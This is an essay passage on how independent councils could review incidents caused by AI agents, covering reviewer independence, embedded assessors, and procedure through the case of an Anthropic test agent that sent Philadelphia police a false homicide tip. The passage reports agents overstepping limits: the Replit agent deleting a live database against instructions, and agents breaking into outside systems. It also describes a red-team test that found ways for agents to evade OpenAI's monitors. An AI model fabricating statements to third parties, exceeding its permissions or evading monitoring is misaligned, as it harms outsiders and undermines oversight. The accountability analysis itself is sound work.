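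Iyer lists a failure from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it could delete the database only because someone had given it access.

The 82% is a rough figure. Telukunta and colleagues set out to show that failures cross layers, and they used an AI model to sort the incidents. A second model from another company agreed with the first only moderately (kappa of 0.64), and the paper's first author settled the disagreements. Public reports also omit much of what happened inside a company, which could hide further causes.

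An incident can have several causes without several people being at fault, because the council still has to ask what each person should and could have done. Its members are most likely to disagree on those questions.

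## Who controls the review, and are its findings acted on?

Careful reviewers can still get a case wrong if the company under review controls what they see and what they may publish. Reviewers can be independent in some respects and not others, so it helps to ask who holds each of five powers: appointing the reviewers, paying them, setting the scope, removing text from the report, and ending the review.

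A company may hold some powers over a review but not others. A trust pays the members of Meta's Oversight Board, but Meta wrote their remit. METR took no fee for its inquiry into the July breach, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact the report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays a reviewer comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

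Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool, not the factory, paid the auditor a flat fee.
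- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful only in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs most.

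The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. An AI company that pays its reviewers through a central fund but still chooses them can't count on the same result.

METR's main problem is its need for access, not fees. A company can decline to invite it back, just as a Gujarat factory could drop its auditor. Assigning reviewers at random would help because a company could not pick the most lenient one. But so few teams can currently do the work that the companies would soon know all of them.

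Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of an audit, would only partly work for reviews of AI agent incidents. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large difference exposes a bad audit. A second team could likewise check a timeline or whether a set of transcripts is complete, but it could not check in the same way whether a manager had been careless, because honest reviewers often disagree about that.

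Financial auditing has adopted some of the same ideas. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress made a committee of the board, not management, responsible for hiring a company's auditor. It also created a body, funded by a levy on companies and brokers, to inspect auditors' work. In 46% of the audits it inspected in its 2023 cycle, that body found that auditors had gathered too little evidence. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the body picks many audits that look risky. Its inspections still uncover a lot of poor work that auditors had signed off.

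AI has no comparable levy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model could hurt that business.

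### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Another American body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, achieved a good deal without formal powers until the government dismissed its members. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, on President Biden's orders, to review major cyberattacks. Its part-time members were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and outside experts, many of them from technology and security companies. The board could not subpoena anyone.

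The department also greatly influenced what the board examined. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had entered federal agencies' networks through a supplier's software update. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and never published a review of SolarWinds.

The board's most important report, published in April 2024, was about Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also found that Microsoft had publicly offered a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, realised it lacked evidence for this, and left the statement uncorrected for months while the board kept asking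 about it. With these findings, the board came close to assigning responsibility for the incident.

A board that includes industry members has to manage conflicts of interest when it reviews their competitors. Heather Adkins, a Google executive who was the board's deputy chair, recused herself from the Microsoft review. This removed an obvious conflict but left the review without one of the board's most experienced security engineers.

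Microsoft cooperated although it could have refused. Two months after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. The company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, and officials from some of its customers sat on the board, so refusing would have risked those sales. An AI developer with few government contracts would feel less of this pressure.

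In January 2025, immediately after President Trump took office, the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including this board, saying it was ending a misuse of resources. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies.

Biden had created the board by executive order, so no statute protected its members. A statute would have helped, but it doesn't always prevent removals. Federal law lets the president remove a member of the NTSB only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, yet Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The NTSB could keep working because it had other members and a permanent staff.

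### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In autumn 2026, AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. These assessors study models and safeguards and do not decide who was responsible for an incident, but a council reviewing an AI company would need similar access.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged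 material, and details of how its models are built.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors of its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is one of them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

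OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes parts of Apollo's:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to the agreed assessment; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
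| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides whether text falls into the agreed categories | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Both may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

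OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the November terms fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

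Some of the terms would seriously hinder an incident review. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI control over testimony against itself. Suppose one of the people on call on 27 June had told Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning. If no message recorded the exchange, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined.

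Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, so a public report under these terms would have had to leave out the results on that model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with power over the company will see them, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to act on them.

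METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of what it could and could not discuss.

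By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, found that apart from the removals it disclosed, none had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since the causes of rapid progress are among a developer's most valuable secrets, while a timeline of who received a warning, and when, is of little use to a competitor. A company could therefore keep the right to remove technical secrets from an incident report, but not what its managers knew.

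Assessors also need some freedom to choose their questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published the areas it wanted outsiders to test and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's plan for METR gives assessors more freedom. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI selects the training run, and METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. If METR's July terms had worked this way, the team could have asked why the test restarted.

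Personal and commercial ties can weaken a reviewer even when the written terms are good. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Goodfire has a different problem, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

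Gyges is right about Anthropic's power to revoke METR's access. That power undermines Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to resident bank examiners, because a bank cannot remove the examiners its regulator sends. The argument that social ties soften the review is weaker, because METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. But outsiders can't tell whether a team with no friends at the company would have been harsher.

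### The OpenAI dismissals

Good access terms are of little use if employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had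 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that the firings show the danger of letting companies police themselves (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). His conclusion is fair if the researchers' account is right. But both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. OpenAI investigated the conduct, judged it and imposed the penalty, and no outside body has published a ruling on the dispute.

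Whoever was right, an OpenAI employee thinking of telling an assessor about an ignored warning now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with METR. California's SB 53 protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients.

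OpenAI's system of approving employees in advance could reduce this fear for those on the list, because they know they may speak. However, it also lets the company choose the witnesses. Anthropic's approach of encouraging all staff to talk avoids that problem, but employees would be safer with a written rule that the company will not punish anyone for what they tell a reviewer in good faith.

### How often investigators get their way

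Even an independent review with willing witnesses may change nothing. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says recipients have adopted more than 80% of them, an impressive share for a body that cannot order anyone to comply. But the board itself decides whether a response is good enough, and it counts a recommendation as adopted even if adoption took years.

Within months of the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the National Transportation Safety Board asked for measures to keep the vapour in fuel tanks from igniting. The recommendation eventually succeeded, but the FAA did not issue its main rule requiring such equipment until 2008, so airliners flew for twelve years without the full protection.

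In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided in midair near Washington as the jet was coming in to land. Investigators found that the FAA's own data had contained warning signs. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 400 feet vertically and about a nautical mile horizontally of each other 15,214 times.

In March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended banning helicopters from part of the route when aircraft were using certain runways. The transportation secretary accepted the recommendation the same day. The change needed no new equipment, and one department had the authority to make it.

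The NTSB's final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations, and many were harder to carry out. The board again urged, as it had since 2008, that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In December 2025 the Senate had passed a bill to require this, but the Pentagon withdrew its support in February, and the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The investigators could explain why the equipment would save lives, but only Congress or the regulators could make operators install it.

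The number of adopted recommendations is also a poor measure of how useful they were. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined 227 investigations of serious harm in hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated only 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, meaning changes such as redesigned equipment that make an error harder to commit. They rated 48% as weak, which included training and new written policies. A hospital could adopt every weak recommendation and still depend on tired staff to remember a rule. Similarly, telling the furniture retailer's managers to read the policy on agents would be easier than removing their power to override it, but would probably prevent fewer deletions.

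### Changes at AI companies after outside reviews

The record for AI companies is short, but outside findings have already led to some changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise its public report in response.

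In a later case, it is harder to tell whether the review had an effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to its observations of current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, but Anthropic may have been about to decide this anyway.

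The clearest change came at OpenAI. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which describes a three-week test by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitors. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

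All of these findings concerned a company's models, monitoring or evidence, and its engineers and researchers could act on them without admitting fault. A finding that an executive should have stopped a test, or that the company owes a victim money, would meet much more resistance. Microsoft accepted blame in 2024 under pressure from Congress and its largest customers, but no outside reviewer has yet tested whether an AI developer would do the same.

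## Procedures for reaching a credible decision

A company that dislikes a council's finding will look for faults in how the council reached it. Good procedure gives it fewer to find and also protects the engineers and managers under review. British law offers two well-developed models: public inquiries, which examine disasters and scandals under the Inquiries Act 2005, and the disciplinary tribunals that judge doctors, lawyers and other professionals.

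### Does a fair procedure make people accept the result?

People tend to think a decision is fairer if they had a chance to speak. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) by giving 179 students a task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenters set the target, some only when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late rated it fairer than those who never spoke. This supports a right of reply, but a company could also make its staff feel fairly treated by holding hearings that change nothing.

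Giving reasons can also make a decision more credible. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) had people read about decisions in schools. Decision-makers who met in private could gain legitimacy by carefully justifying the result afterwards. Open meetings did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. A council can therefore deliberate in private, as long as it justifies its decision carefully.

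In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best.

However, whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) found something similar for government decisions in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, where many experiments showed that getting the outcome they wanted affected people's acceptance far more than the procedure did. A council can't expect a developer to welcome a finding against it, or a victim to welcome one that clears everybody. Catching mistakes,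 such as blaming a manager for ignoring a warning that never arrived, is a better reason for careful procedure than winning acceptance.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up small tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the agent reached a page where the Philadelphia police collect tips about an unsolved homicide. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the agent wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the agent left the name and contact fields empty.

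Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and police say it took another nine days to tell them. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports instead that the tip entered police records and only the notification email went to spam.

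Suppose Anthropic had agreed in advance to let an outside panel of five judge cases like this. Anthropic both trained the model and ran the test, so the panel would not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer.

### Opening the case and preserving the evidence

A council needs a written trigger so that nobody can quietly leave out an embarrassing case. Under the Inquiries Act, a minister can open an inquiry into events that have caused public concern or could cause it. The trigger for an AI agent council could be more precise and cover any unintended action by an agent that affects a person or a computer outside the company. Staff and outsiders should both be able to refer a case.

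A trigger that required serious harm would miss the Philadelphia tip, and one that required the agent to break an explicit instruction might miss it too. Anthropic had told the agent not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive". But ABC News reports that these instructions did not ban submitting forms, so a lawyer could argue that the agent had stayed within its limits. The broader trigger avoids that argument, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip as a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted.

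Next, on the same day, the council orders that the records be preserved. Routine deletion can erase agents' records, and people may be tempted to edit or delete their messages. Intentionally destroying or concealing relevant documents during a British inquiry is a crime. American courts expect a company to suspend routine deletion once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit.

In this case, the order would have gone out on 28 September. It would have covered the transcript, the exact model version, every draft of the instructions, the code that chose the pages, the output of any monitors, and staff messages about the test. The panel would also have asked the police to keep their copy of the tip and the log of their spam filter. Many email systems delete spam after about a month, so the council can lose evidence if a company waits to warn a victim.

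The panel should also find out whether anyone was supposed to monitor the test. After other Anthropic models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the Office of Rep. Casar asked in a letter whether the company had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Both questions apply to the Philadelphia test.

### Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

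The Inquiries Act bars a minister from appointing anyone with a direct interest in the matter or a close association with an interested party, unless the connection could not reasonably be thought to affect their impartiality. The exception would be useful for AI councils, because many of the people qualified to serve on them know one another. A member who once shared an office with an Anthropic engineer could disclose this and stay, but one who owns Anthropic shares should step aside.

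British medical tribunals usually have three members, including at least one doctor and one person from outside the profession. For the Philadelphia case, a legally trained chair could sit with two engineers, someone who has handled police tips, and a member of the public. The engineers should not work for Anthropic or a direct competitor, or come from METR's team at Anthropic, which depends on the company for access. A fund that Anthropic does not control would pay all five.

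Anthropic or the police could object to a member. The other four members would rule on the objection and publish their reasons, so that no member rules alone on their own conflict of interest.

### Settling the facts before judging anyone

The General Medical Council (GMC) investigates complaints about British doctors, and since 2012 a separate tribunal service has heard serious cases. The tribunal first decides what happened, then whether the doctor is fit to practise, and finally what penalty, if any, to impose. This order makes it harder for members to fit the evidence to a conclusion they have already reached. It also limits hindsight bias, because members can establish what each person knew at the time before they discuss what that person should have done.

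British inquiries separate fact from law even more firmly, because the Inquiries Act gives them no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. They can still make findings from which readers might infer liability. The Philadelphia panel could follow the same rule, stating who was responsible and leaving a court to decide whether anyone owes the city money.

The council also has to decide how sure it must be. Most British professional tribunals use the civil standard, which means more likely than not. The tribunal for solicitors required proof beyond reasonable doubt until 2019, when it adopted the civil standard. This lower standard suits a council that mainly orders repairs, but a council that can end someone's career might reasonably require stronger proof.

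A report can also show how confident its author is in each finding. Sir Robert Owen, a retired judge, did this in his 2016 report on the poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko. He wrote that he was "sure" when he had found a fact to the criminal standard. He was sure that two named men had carried out the poisoning, but concluded only that President Putin had "probably" approved it.

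The main facts of the Philadelphia case would sort like this:

| Fact | Public evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the tip | Anthropic and the police agree | Sure |
| The police first heard on 7 October | The police gave this date; a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October | Probable |
| The agent was only producing sample text, not trying to mislead anyone | Anthropic's reading of its own transcript | Possible, until the panel reads the transcript |
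| The tip stayed out of police records | The police said it went to spam; Novaknown reports that it entered the records | Unresolved |

The dates may not conflict, because the company may have given a first warning one day and its full findings the next. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, reports that police officials met with Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny dates the meeting to 8 October. Why the agent acted as it did matters more for fixing the model than for judging the people who ran it. To investigate this, the panel could have Anthropic run the same model repeatedly on a copy of the page.

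### Five questions that decide responsibility

A council should publish its test of responsibility before it hears any cases. Otherwise it could choose a test to fit the result it wants, and nobody could know in advance what the council expects of them. The council would put these questions to each party it might hold responsible:

1. Did this party have a duty to prevent this kind of harm?
2. Did it have enough control to do so?
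3. Was the risk foreseeable at the time?
4. Did it fall short of reasonable care?
5. Did that failure contribute to the harm?

The council holds a party responsible only if every answer is yes. Most of the test comes from the law of negligence, and the question about control comes from Matthias's control principle. A party that was careless but did not contribute to the harm may still have to change how it works. The council should describe the carelessness as a lapse, not as responsibility for the harm.

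If a finding requires five separate yes answers, a council could judge each one more likely than not and still reach a conclusion that is probably wrong. For example, if each answer is 80% likely to be yes and the answers are independent, the chance that all five are yes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The answers are usually correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but members should finish by asking whether the finding as a whole meets the more-likely-than-not standard of proof.

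The panel would apply the test separately to three alleged failures: letting the agent submit forms on live websites, taking 72 days to discover the tip, and taking nine more days to tell the police.

#### Letting the agent submit forms

Anyone who sends an agent to strangers' websites has a duty to keep it from deceiving those strangers. Anthropic also had control, because it wrote the instructions, chose how the software picked pages, and could have made the software block form submissions.

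The risk was foreseeable because a random selection of web pages will eventually include one where a false entry matters. The list of banned actions shows that someone at Anthropic had already thought about what the agent might do on live sites. The panel doesn't need to rely on the summer's better-known break-ins, and it shouldn't, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them only after the tip.

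The hardest question is whether Anthropic took reasonable care. If the test did not need to submit real forms, blocking them would have interfered little with it, and relying on a model to interpret the word "destructive" fell short of reasonable care. A block would also have stopped the tip, so the failure contributed to whatever harm the tip did. By the police's account, a false statement reached the department and officials had to spend time dealing with it, so Anthropic would be responsible for a small harm.

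The panel would also consider the person who wrote the instructions, who is the easiest individual to blame. If this person used a standard company template and no rule required a second person to check it, the managers who let such tests run without a check would be more responsible than the writer.

#### Taking 72 days to discover the tip

Anthropic was already checking its models' behaviour that summer, but some of those checks would probably have missed this case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test or getting onto the internet unexpectedly, whereas the Philadelphia agent was supposed to be on the internet. The company also searched transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models, but Haiku 4.5 had already been released.

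A larger search for incidents is harder to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. On 9 September, Anthropic reported finding no other cases as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about.

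If this scan did not include the Philadelphia transcript, nobody had effectively checked what the agent was doing on other people's websites for more than two months, which falls short of reasonable care. But if the tip sat unread in a spam folder, finding it sooner would have made almost no difference to the police, so the late discovery would be a lapse that did no further harm.

#### Taking nine days to tell the police

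Anthropic said it shared its finding as soon as its technical review was complete. If its staff spent those nine days checking what had happened, the company had a fair reason to wait before sending a full account. But it could have sent a two-line warning on the first day, so the panel would probably find a minor lapse.

The panel could not hold Anthropic to rules that did not yet exist. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, but only after Anthropic's announcement. The federal guidance on agent incidents came even later.

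The panel should still ask about the timing. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the police two days before it planned to publish its own report. Staff messages would probably show whether this was a coincidence or the company held back the warning until its publication was ready.

Different assumptions would change several of the findings:

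| Assumption | Finding if it is true | Finding if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The test did not need real forms | Anthropic fell short by not blocking them | It may have been reasonable to allow forms on sites that had agreed to the test, but not on random ones |
| The author of the instructions broke no company rule | The managers are mainly responsible | The author shares responsibility, if the rule was clear and staff normally followed it |
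| The scan of 481 million transcripts did not include this one | Nobody had effectively checked the agent's actions | A review missed the tip or ranked it too low, so the panel would examine how the review worked |
| The tip stayed out of police records | The late discovery did no further harm | The late discovery left a false statement in a homicide file for weeks, so Anthropic is also responsible for that |
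| Staff spent the nine days checking facts | The late warning was a minor lapse | If someone delayed it for publicity reasons, the lapse was serious |

### Warning letters and the right to reply

A British inquiry may not publish explicit or significant criticism of a person without first sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable chance to respond. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, the letter must state the criticism, the facts behind it and the evidence for those facts. The recipient must keep the letter confidential.

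The Philadelphia panel would write to Anthropic, and separately to whoever wrote the instructions and to any manager it might criticise. Each person would need an adviser separate from the company's lawyers. A manager might reply, for example, that she had asked to block form submissions and a more senior colleague had refused. If messages confirmed this, the panel would drop its criticism of her and write to the colleague.

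The panel sends a letter to anyone it intends to criticise, including a victim, so the police would get one too if the panel intended to criticise how they handled the tip.

Letting people reply to criticism before a report is published takes time. The inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war began in 2009 and reported in 2016, and critics blamed this stage for some of the delay. A council can set a deadline for replies, such as 14 days, and extend it only for a stated reason. It should not delay urgent safety measures while it waits for replies, since it can pause a test without criticising anyone.

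### Publishing reasons and disagreements

The panel's report should answer each of the five questions and give the evidence for each answer. Raftari recommends tracing every claim to a particular source, because a publisher's name next to a paragraph does not show which sentence it supports. Readers who disagree with the panel can then identify the step where they think it went wrong.

Members of a British inquiry must sign its report, which must reflect any disagreement among them. In the Philadelphia case, four members might find that Anthropic should have blocked forms. The fifth might argue that a ban on "destructive" submissions was a normal precaution in July 2026, when few people had seen an agent file a false police tip. Publishing this dissent would show Anthropic that the panel had considered the company's best argument, and would show future panels how close the case had been.

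The report should be public except where the panel has a specific reason to withhold something. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its own account, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named. Those are good reasons to withhold a name or a technical detail for a while. The police have also not said which homicide the tip concerned, and the panel should leave that out for the family's sake. Anthropic could request other redactions, but the panel would decide whether to make them, and it should publish when each manager learned of the tip even if Anthropic objects.

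The panel would normally identify staff by role rather than by name. British medical tribunals name doctors partly so that patients and employers can check them, but engineers have no patients, and being named in a widely read report can affect someone for years. Senior executives are an exception because they act publicly for the company.

### Remedies, appeals and a date for checking the fix

A remedy should deal with both the cause the panel found and the incident's effects on people. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. A panel would probably have ordered less for one false tip, but the same report disclosed other unintended actions, including models exploiting flaws in outside servers. For the police, the panel could require a written correction to any record containing the tip and payment for staff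 time spent on the incident.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also built tools that, in tests, blocked every case it had described. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the engineers knew those cases when they built the tools. The panel should ask for a test on forms the engineers have not seen, using copies of websites so that a failure would not send another false report to a real office.

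It should also set a pass mark. If an agent makes no forbidden submissions in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean runs would therefore rule out a rate above 1%, but at that rate an agent that visited 100,000 pages could still make 1,000 forbidden submissions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible for software that can run around the clock.

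A medical tribunal that suspends a doctor or restricts their work can order a review hearing before that order expires. The Philadelphia panel could likewise set a review for January 2027 and require Anthropic to keep live internet access off until then. An outside tester would run the checks. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which also assesses OpenAI, said Anthropic's disclosures underscored the need for credible third-party verification.

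Anyone the panel criticises should be able to appeal to people who did not sit on the case. British doctors have 28 days to appeal to a court against a serious sanction. A separate watchdog can also challenge a decision it thinks is too lenient to protect the public. The Philadelphia panel could give the police the same right, so that appeals can make findings harsher as well as milder. The grounds for appeal should be limited to new evidence, an unfair procedure or a conclusion the evidence cannot support, because a complete rehearing would double the cost of every case. A ban on restarting a test should stay in force during the appeal.

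### What a small company could shorten

A company with 20 employees can't assemble five independent experts every time an agent sends a bad email. It can use a much lighter version for most cases:

| Step | Shorter version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Keep the same trigger, but let one person close trivial cases with a written note |
| Preserving records | No shorter version; copying the transcript and settings takes minutes |
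| Choosing members | One reviewer from outside the team, or someone from another company if everyone was involved |
| Establishing the facts | The reviewer writes the timeline and has those involved correct it before considering blame |
| Test and standard of proof | The same five questions and the civil standard, which cost nothing to adopt |
| Warning and reply | A private conversation, a written note of the criticism and two days to answer |
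| Reasons | One page, with any objection attached |
| Publication | Send it to the people affected, and publish it if outsiders were at serious risk |
| Remedy | Fix the permission or setting, and compensate anyone who lost money |
| Appeal | One outside lawyer or a director who took no part in the case |
| Checking the fix | Someone other than the person who made the fix tests it on an agreed date |

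The person who set the agent's permissions should not review the incident, even at a small company. If the founder set them, someone outside the company has to judge the case. Several small companies could agree to review one another's incidents, provided that no two of them always review each other, since each would then have a reason to be lenient.

A small company should use the full procedure if its agent seriously harms an outsider, or if the finding could lead to someone losing their job. It may have to borrow a panel from a trade association or hire an arbitrator, and it should arrange this before an incident happens.
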